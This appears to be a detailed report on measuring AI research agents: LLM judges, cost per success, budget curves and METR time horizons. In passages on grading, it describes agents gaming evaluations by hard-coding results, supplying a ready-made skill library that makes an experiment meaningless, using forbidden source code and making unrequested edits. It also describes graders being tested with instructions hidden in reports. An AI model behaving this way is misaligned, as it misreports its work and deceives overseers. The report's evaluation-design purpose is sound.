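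Falck and colleagues asked 20 people who had a doctorate or were working toward one to rank several runs at the same task from best to worst. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how well these rankings agreed with the judge's. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of runs in the same order.

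| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with itself, on a second grading | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge with a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Judge without a task-specific rubric, with a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The judge's scores are consistent, but they match human opinion much less closely. Consistency helps training, because random variation in the scores makes learning unstable, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. The experts also disagreed a lot with each other, so it is hard to say which ranking was correct. All these figures come from tasks chosen because the two judges disagreed most about them, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Even on these tasks, the task-specific rubric improved agreement with people only slightly.

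### Catching results that no experiment produced

A judge that reads only a report can mistake an invented number for a measured one. To prevent this, PaperBench runs the script afresh and, when the judge checks a result, shows it only documentation and the files that the script created or changed during that run. PaperBenchX, like the audit in RECLAIM, requires records that support what the agent reports. If an agent reports that a simulation converged, the judge needs the log that shows it. For a reported measurement, the judge needs both the raw output and the analysis.

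Rerunning the script does not catch everything, because the script can print a number that the agent hard-coded. Falck and colleagues found subtler versions of this problem. One paper tests whether an agent in the game Minecraft can use skills it has learned to solve new tasks. The best Claude run skipped the learning and supplied a ready-made library that already included the skills for solving the test tasks. The code ran and produced a figure, so a grader has to read the code to notice that the experiment no longer tested the paper's claim.

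Wu and colleagues tested their graders with deliberately faulty submissions, including incomplete logs and results copied from one version of an experiment to another. They hid instructions to the judge in some reports to see whether these could change the grade. In other tests, they damaged one input and checked that only the requirements depending on it lost credit. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all ten agents, including one built on GPT-5.6 Sol itself and one built on GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI. Any preference by the grader for work like its own would have favored those two agents.

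Even when a judge detects dishonesty, averaging can weaken the penalty. Replica's five points count equally, so a run with 0 for honesty and 1 for everything else would still score 0.8, though the judge would probably lower some of the other scores too. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues applied a stricter rule. They gave a zero to the whole run if an agent had used a forbidden source, such as the original authors' code, which happened in ten of 646 runs.

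## What do completion time, iterations, tool calls and cost measure?

Completion time, iterations, tool calls and cost all measure the effort behind a run. But each also depends on things other than the agent's skill, such as hardware speed or how the harness packages commands.

| Measure | What it counts | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | Clock time from the start of the run to the submission | Model speed, hardware, waiting for experiments |
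| Iterations | Cycles of changing the work, running it and looking at the result | How long one execution takes, and whether a quick test counts |
| Tool calls | Requests from the model to the harness | How much the agent can do in one call |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Reasoning settings, how the harness shortens old history |
| GPU-hours | Number of GPUs times hours of use | Type of GPU |
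| Money | Tokens times their price, plus any computing costs | Price changes and discounts |

The successful leaf run took about eleven minutes, and training the program took at least four of them. A model that produced text twice as fast could shorten only the other seven, so the run would still take at least 7.5 minutes. If the experiment took two days, a faster model would hardly change the completion time.

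GPU-hours do not account for differences in hardware. MLE-bench scores agents by the medals they would have won in 75 machine-learning competitions. *Pro² Agent* (2026) lists published MLE-bench results in which one system had 12 hours on a V100, a GPU from 2017, and another had 12 hours on the much faster H200. Their medal rates were 35.1% and 65.3%, but the systems also used different language models, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the hardware.

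A model's price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost. R&D World reports a comparison in which Claude Opus 5 cost $12.50 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $15. Opus 5 still cost 21% more per unit of work at its cheapest setting and 80% more at high effort, because it wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The testers had developed the prompt with GPT-5.6, which may have put Opus 5 at a disadvantage. Using more tokens does not always improve the result. On the programming benchmark FrontierCode, Opus 5's scores fell at effort settings above high because it made edits that nobody had asked for.

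### Tool calls in different harnesses

In one harness, the leaf task might take eight tool calls: list the files, open the paper, open the code, write the function, run the command, correct a line, run the command again and submit. Another harness might let the agent combine commands, so it could read everything in one call, write and run the function in a second, correct and rerun it in a third, and submit in a fourth. The agent would have done the same work in half as many calls, with two iterations in both cases.

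Limits on the number of actions have the same problem. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark for engineering software, allows 200 turns on most tasks when the agent uses a program's graphical interface, but 100 when it types commands. AutoExperiment's limit of 50 actions would allow more work in a harness that accepts longer scripts.

Tool calls are more informative within one harness because every agent has the same tools. If an agent needs 20 calls with one function missing and 60 with two missing, the second task probably required much more searching or debugging. Comparisons between models still need some care, since one model may tend to put more commands into each call.

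Iterations are easier to compare between harnesses, but they vary greatly in value, and many small improvements can add up to less than a few large ones. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, gives agents 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, programming and other fields. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted work less often than GPT-5.5 but finished with a higher average score (51.3 against 48.4). GPT-5.4 had the highest share of submissions that improved on its own best score, but its final average was only 39.3.

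Most iterations may fail even in a productive run. In one EdgeBench task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions, of which only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Those 27 took the score from 42.8 to 67.0.

### Why the faster agent can be worse

The time needed to solve a task is known only for runs that solve it. An agent that solves only easy tasks can therefore have a short average time. Suppose two agents try the same five tasks with a limit of two hours:

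| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved in 10 minutes | Solved in 10 minutes |
| 2 | Solved in 20 minutes | Solved in 15 minutes |
| 3 | Gave up after 5 minutes | Solved in 50 minutes |
| 4 | Gave up after 5 minutes | Solved in 65 minutes |
| 5 | Gave up after 5 minutes | Unsolved after 120 minutes |

Agent B solved twice as many tasks as agent A, and it was at least as fast on both tasks that agent A solved. Average completion times are misleading here because they make agent A look faster. Its successful runs average 15 minutes, and agent B's average 35. Counting failed runs is even more misleading, with averages of 9 and 52 minutes, because agent A lowers its average by giving up quickly.

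The solution is to count every task and report the share solved by each time limit:

| Time limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 40% | 40% |
| 60 minutes | 40% | 60% |
| 120 minutes | 40% | 80% |

Agent B is never behind. It also passes the halfway mark after 50 minutes, which agent A never does.

*RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of physical puzzles for robots, reports the share of trials solved over time. In one of its two settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 5.6% of 270 trials within 15 minutes, 46.3% within an hour, 68.2% within two hours and 85.6% by the end. Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 74.1% by two hours. Astra led until minute 77, trailed from minute 80 to minute 160, and regained the lead at minute 163.

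These figures all come from runs with the full time limit, and the agents could see how much time remained. An agent that knew it had only 15 minutes might have worked differently and solved more than 5.6%. Finding out would require separate runs with each limit.

### The cost of one success

Suppose a person keeps rerunning an agent until it succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts E satisfies

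E = 1 + (1 − p)E

because the person always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. This gives E = 1/p. If an attempt costs c on average, counting failures as well as successes, then

expected cost per success = c / p

The formula also assumes that the person can recognize a success perfectly and at no cost. If each check costs k, the formula becomes (c + k) / p. Here are two invented agents:

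| Agent | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost per success with a $20 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 20% | $10 | $110 |
| B | $6 | 75% | $8 | $35 |

Agent A costs a third as much as agent B per attempt but more per success. That gap grows much larger when an expert has to check each attempt, because agent A needs an average of five checks per success, compared with 1.3 for agent B.

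Agents with the same success rate can differ in cost too. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, but Fable 5.1 cost $75 in total, or $1.29 per success, while Opus 5 cost $120, or $2.07 per success.

The assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success is often wrong. Fable 5.1 attempted each of the 21 tasks three times and solved 20 of them at least once, so three of its five failures were on the same task. The formula gives about 1.09 attempts per success, but all three attempts at that task failed, and further ones might too.

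Using the average success rate can therefore underestimate how many attempts an agent needs. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, from which we would expect two attempts per success. But the easy tasks need 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones need 10, so the agent needs about 5.6 attempts per task to solve them all.

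An unreliable check can also make an agent look more efficient. In the earlier example of retries with an imperfect checker, the agent gets an answer accepted after about two attempts, rather than the 2.9 a perfect checker would require, because the imperfect checker accepts some wrong answers.

Anyone choosing an agent for a fixed budget needs the outcome and cost of each run, but these records are often incomplete. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reconstructs 58,197 such records from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. It had to exclude four of 11 benchmarks because outcome or token data was missing, and it estimated some other missing costs.

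Cost per success makes little sense for a benchmark that gives only partial scores, so score and cost have to be reported together. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% at $105 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra averaged 44.2% at $235. Taking Astra's best result from eight attempts at each task raised its score to 58.3%, but eight attempts cost about $1,877. A single attempt by Fable 5.2 scored 3.7 points lower than that and cost about an eighteenth as much.

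### Score against budget

A benchmark with one time limit measures performance only at that limit, and a different limit can change which agent is best. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), agents repair damaged neural networks, and the score is the share of lost performance they recover. Raising the limit from 25 minutes to two hours increased Gemini 4 Neon's score from 25% to 83%, which took it past GPT-6.2 Sol at 65%. This test covered only nine problems with two runs each, but a 58-point gain is unlikely to be luck alone.

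On EdgeBench, most of the improvement comes early:

| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 |

ByteDance's researchers found that a simple curve fits the averages closely:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S(t) is the average of the best scores reached by time t, S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β is how steeply it rises. With S_max = 56, t_mid = 0.77 hours and β = 0.87, the curve stays within half a point of Opus 4.8's reported scores. It predicts 53.3 after 24 hours, so doubling the time again would add only two points.

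This regularity appears only in averages over many tasks. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then suddenly improve. The fitted ceiling may also be lower than the best result the task allows. *RSI-Forge* (2026) points out that gains may shrink because the agent searches poorly or makes little use of earlier results, even if better solutions exist.

An agent's score can also depend on whether its time is continuous or split into separate runs. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run. When the researchers split the same 12 hours into six fresh starts and kept the best result, it scored 36.1. The agent therefore benefited from its accumulated work and feedback, not only from having time for more attempts.

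More time or money doesn't always improve results much. *Pro² Agent* won medals in 53 MLE-bench competitions (70.7%) with a 24-hour limit and 57 (76.0%) with a 48-hour limit. Each limit was tested with one run, so chance could explain the difference. In *RSIGym* (2026), where agents try to improve a smaller language model, doubling the budget from $500 to $1,000 improved results in three of four comparisons, but two of those gains were under three percentage points.

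### Agents against human experts

The best-known example of two such curves crossing is from RE-Bench, where agents in 2024 scored higher than human experts when both had two hours per task, but lower when both had more time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the same pattern for the agents of 2024 and 2025 on AI research tasks, with experts starting more slowly but making better use of additional time.

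In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. The model had 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. Google scored four tasks by the best attempt. It scored the fifth by the average, because the agent could not see its score on that task and so could not have picked its best attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was still far below Google's alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model can fully automate the work of one of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Gemini 4 has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Gemini 3 Pro might also have done better in one long run than in the 16 separate attempts, if it gained from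 continuous work as Opus 4.8 later did on EdgeBench.

Newer agents do much better against a different human standard. *REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) gave agents 100 open-ended problems from 23 scientific fields. The agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. REE compares the result with an established expert solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, and on average both passed it within the first two hours. GLM-5.3 beat the expert solution on 67 problems and Grok 4.7 on 61, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

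REE does not show whether experts would still pull ahead with more time, because its expert solutions are fixed. Experts in RE-Bench could keep improving their work as the budget grew, but only the agent can improve in REE, so a longer limit can only help it. The agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods, which is useful but not necessarily a new scientific idea. EconoTimes also notes that each agent tried each problem only once, so it is unclear how consistently they would win.

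### Signs of a fault

Process measures are most useful for finding out why a run failed. An agent that repeats the same tool call and keeps getting the same result may be stuck, like the CORE-Bench agents that kept installing the same library. An agent that checks every few minutes whether training has finished also repeats the same call, but its results change.

A long gap between tool calls could mean that an experiment is running, a program has frozen or the model is slow to reply. The log and GPU activity usually show which. A busy GPU suggests that an experiment is running, while an idle GPU during a command that should be training a model suggests that the program has frozen. If no command is running, the model or the harness is probably causing the delay.

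Unused budget can show that an agent gave up early, as it did for many unsuccessful runs in RECLAIM. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares two models on four research problems with a 12-hour limit. On three of them, one model stopped after 0.2 to 1.3 hours and scored 8 to 27 points lower than the other, which used all 12 hours. On the fourth, the same model worked for 11.4 hours and still scored 25 points lower, so stopping early was not its only weakness.

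Spending more of the budget does not necessarily produce better results. In RSIGym, GPT-6 Sol spent only 6.5% of its budget and came last of six agents, but Claude Opus 5.5 spent the most, 83%, and came second to Claude Opus 5.

These measures become less useful if developers reward agents for them. Google penalized long reasoning when training Gemini 3 Pro, to make the model more efficient. A similar reward for fewer tool calls could teach an agent to pack its work into long scripts that are harder for people to follow. Rewarding speed could encourage it to skip checks or give up, and rewarding iterations could encourage trivial changes. Cost per success is harder to exploit, because giving up on a solvable task lowers the success rate as well as the cost. But it still rewards cheap answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

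## Can human working time put tasks of every size on one scale?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's size by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, because an agent's completion time depends on more than the task. A one-line answer and a week-long project are then measured in the same unit, so in principle human time can be used to compare tasks that have little else in common.

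*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR calculates from human working times. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The two hours refer to human working time, not to how long the agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

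An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result. If runs were independent and human time determined the chance of success, that figure would be only about 60%.

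### From timed people to a horizon

The measurement has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths. The 2025 suite had 170, including the RE-Bench tasks. In a three-second task, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names. In a 56-minute task, it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, it rewrites part of a program for testing trading strategies, with the aim of making it 30 times faster.
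2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks under timed conditions, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The 2025 paper used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If there is no usable timing, a researcher estimates one.
3. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each run counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance.
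4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2 whatever the slope. A larger b means that success falls more quickly as tasks get longer. The fit chooses the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each one a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

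METR counts something as one long task only if people could not easily split it into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, writing ten missing functions is ten short tasks if ten people could each write one without talking to the others.

### Why the 50% and 80% horizons can differ tenfold

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon for any success rate p:

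horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

In a technical note of March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A slope of 0.6 comes close to METR's results for this model, and it gives

80% horizon = 12 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.6) = 12 × 0.25^1.67 ≈ 1.2 hours

The 80% horizon is therefore a tenth of the 50% horizon. The ratio between the two is 4^(1/b), which depends only on the slope. This table compares the Opus 4.6 curve with that of an invented agent that has the same 50% horizon but twice the slope:

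| Human time | Success with b = 0.6 | Success with b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 30% |
| **80% horizon** | **1.2 hours** | **3.8 hours** |

The second agent would be much more useful for one-hour jobs, although a chart of 50% horizons would show the two as equal. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

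The formula also gives horizons for higher success rates, but these mean little. For Opus 4.6, it gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR (2026) estimated in a January note that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

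Even the 80% horizon depends partly on results from very hard tasks, because the curve has only two parameters. An agent that improves on those tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon.

### From two seconds to a working week

The March 2025 paper covered models going back to 2019. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while o3, added in a later revision, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend to predict that horizons would reach a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

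In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a suite of 228 tasks, with 31 instead of 14 tasks of at least eight hours. The new suite changed many of the estimates:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
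| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

Progress looked faster because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that trend still used the old estimates for the earliest models. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

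METR also changed the software that runs its evaluations, which had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, the change raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. These differences were well within the margins of error.

By May 2026, the best models had also exceeded the range this suite could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

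On November 20, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would grow to 48 in about seven months, so the new figure fits the earlier ones. However, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the week is a rougher figure than the hours measured in 2025.

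### Tests of judgment

The November update also includes work that a program cannot grade. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

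Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But with only a few tests of judgment, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve.

One likely reason for the gap between these tests and the coding tasks is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts, works best when a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out how good the choice was.

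These grades are also hard to convert into a time horizon. Estimating a horizon requires many tasks of different lengths, each with a clear rule for passing. Even if designing an evaluation takes an expert a week and writing a program takes an engineer a week, Opus 5.5's result on the evaluation design would be hard to predict from its results on the program.

### How uncertain is a horizon?

The choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. It often makes a 50% horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and by more when a model is near the limit of what the suite can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the model's 12-hour estimate literally.

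A few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. On each of four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of runs, whereas Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

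Failures on very easy tasks have a large influence on the fitted curve. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of succeeding at a one-minute task and the agent fails, the penalty in the fit is −ln(0.001) ≈ 6.9, compared with only −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.7 for failing a task with a 50% chance. Minimizing the total penalty therefore flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

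METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the change only added successes, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The gap between the two horizons shrank from about tenfold to about fourfold. The tenfold gap therefore results partly from the curve METR chose, and other reasonable curves also give a smaller gap.

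Human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error. Under METR's noise model, 80% of averages of four successful timings are within a factor of about 1.7. But only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in *Time Horizon 1.1* had human timings.

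This noise can bias the results as well as make them less certain. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which makes agents that solve them look better than they are. To estimate the bias, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizons changed, and projected the trend back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6, but the method is very uncertain.

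METR's estimates for recent models were:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Correct for noisy human times | About 30% lower (0% to 60%) | About 20% higher (0% to 50%) |
| Cap human times at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower | Little change |

These effects overlap, so adding them together would be wrong. At least one correction also goes in the opposite direction. METR ignores failed human attempts because, it says, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them more than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

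The growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, all models get longer horizons, but the doubling time hardly changes. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a consistent error in human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested.

This protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose researchers overestimate the time for the longest tasks by a factor of two but get the short ones right. Newer models, whose horizons depend on the long tasks, would then appear to improve faster than they do. METR acknowledges that such an error could distort its estimate of the acceleration in 2025. The risk is greater for the November figures, because the new suite relies more heavily on estimated times.

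### Is a task that takes people longer also harder for a machine?

Different tasks are difficult for people and for models. A person may need an hour to type a long but routine program that a model writes in seconds, while a model may fail at a visual task that a person does at a glance. If such cases were common, human time would not predict which tasks an agent can complete.

On METR's own tasks, human working time predicts how often models succeed quite well. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. Still, METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model, and ranks this among the biggest sources of uncertainty.

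Nguyen and Fithian tested the relationship in more detail, using results from 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it and compared this with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. An increase in horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

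This mostly affects older models, whose horizons were in the flat range. It could become a problem again, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way beyond that suite's 30-hour limit. A doubling from 40 to 80 hours could be easier or harder than one from four to eight.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability score, which is not in units of human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart may therefore be a good record of how much models have improved on these tasks, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

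In other fields, human time can be a much worse guide. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. METR's January note does not explain this.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems from METR's own code. An agent that can do a contractor's eight-hour task may therefore replace less than two hours of a maintainer's work. METR says its horizons describe the work of someone new to a project, such as a freelancer or a new employee. The agents' success rates on these problems did match what the contractors' times predicted.

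### Software tasks and other kinds of work

The second main objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and automatic grading, and require no knowledge of an existing project. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

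AI companies also train their models on tasks of this kind. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the first suite were in the length range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Most were cybersecurity or machine-learning problems, which companies were already targeting for commercial reasons. Solving one or two more of them could noticeably raise a model's horizon even if the model had not improved similarly at other work.

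METR accepts much of this criticism. Anything a program can grade can also be used for training, so it is hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that does not overestimate real-world performance. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged the overall quality of their work than when a program scored it.

The defense of human working time as a common scale concerns how fast models improve. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. At the same human time, models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on both messy and clean tasks. METR later compared several fields and found similar exponential growth in time horizons, from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for using a computer through its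 screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

These differences make it risky to apply a software horizon to other work. If an agent's horizon is 12 hours for software and 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, it would succeed half the time on visual tasks that take people seven to 18 minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar argument about research inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's. Naam converted scores on a general capability index into horizons instead of using METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

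In research benchmarks, the scale works best for smaller tasks. Writing one function or running released code usually takes people minutes or hours, the range where most of METR's timings fall. Replicating a whole paper is much harder to place on the scale, because even the best human attempts in PaperBench were far from complete at the 48-hour limit.

It is also unclear what a time horizon should measure for open-ended projects. Work that takes months usually involves colleagues, feedback and changes of plan, but all of METR's tasks up to early 2026 were self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can complete a three-year project with regular advice from a manager, or that it can do so entirely alone. METR says there is no right answer, because its suite had no tasks in which an agent works with a person over many exchanges.

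## How does the reliability of single tasks compound across a project?

Suppose a project consists of n steps, all of them necessary. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then it gets through the first two steps with probability p × p and through the whole project with probability

P(project) = pⁿ

An agent that is right 95% of the time therefore completes a 20-step project only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time:

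n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% reliability looks tiny on such a benchmark, but it makes the longest feasible project ten times as long.

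When steps differ in difficulty, the rule multiplies their separate chances of success, so one weak step can account for most of the risk of failure. Nineteen steps at 99% and one at 50% give the project a 41% chance of success. Dividing the project differently doesn't change the result, as long as the chances are measured consistently. Twenty steps at 95% give 36%, as do two ten-step stages at 60% each.

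### From steps to a half-life

Few real projects come with a count of their steps, but human time can stand in for it. If every minute of human work carries the same chance of failure, a task that is twice as long has twice as many chances to fail, and its success rate is squared. The result is a constant hazard rate, which Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The chance of success on a task of length t is

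S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive element, since every further h of human time halves the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p, which is h × ln p / ln 0.5:

| Success rate required | Horizon | If h is 12 hours |
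|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32h | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 0.15h | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 0.014h | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014h | 1 minute |

Ord drew exponential curves through METR's success rates for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. The exponential curve has only one adjustable parameter, one fewer than the logistic. The exponential curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR had measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ord called this evidence suggestive and asked for a formal test.

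If horizons double every seven months, as they did in the data Ord used, an agent's 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026, the delay would be about 22 months. Both figures depend on the hazard being constant.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. About half of their attempts succeeded at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. People may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. The data also mix people of different ability, though, so those who succeeded on long tasks may be the most able.

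### Does the chance of failing fall as a task goes on?

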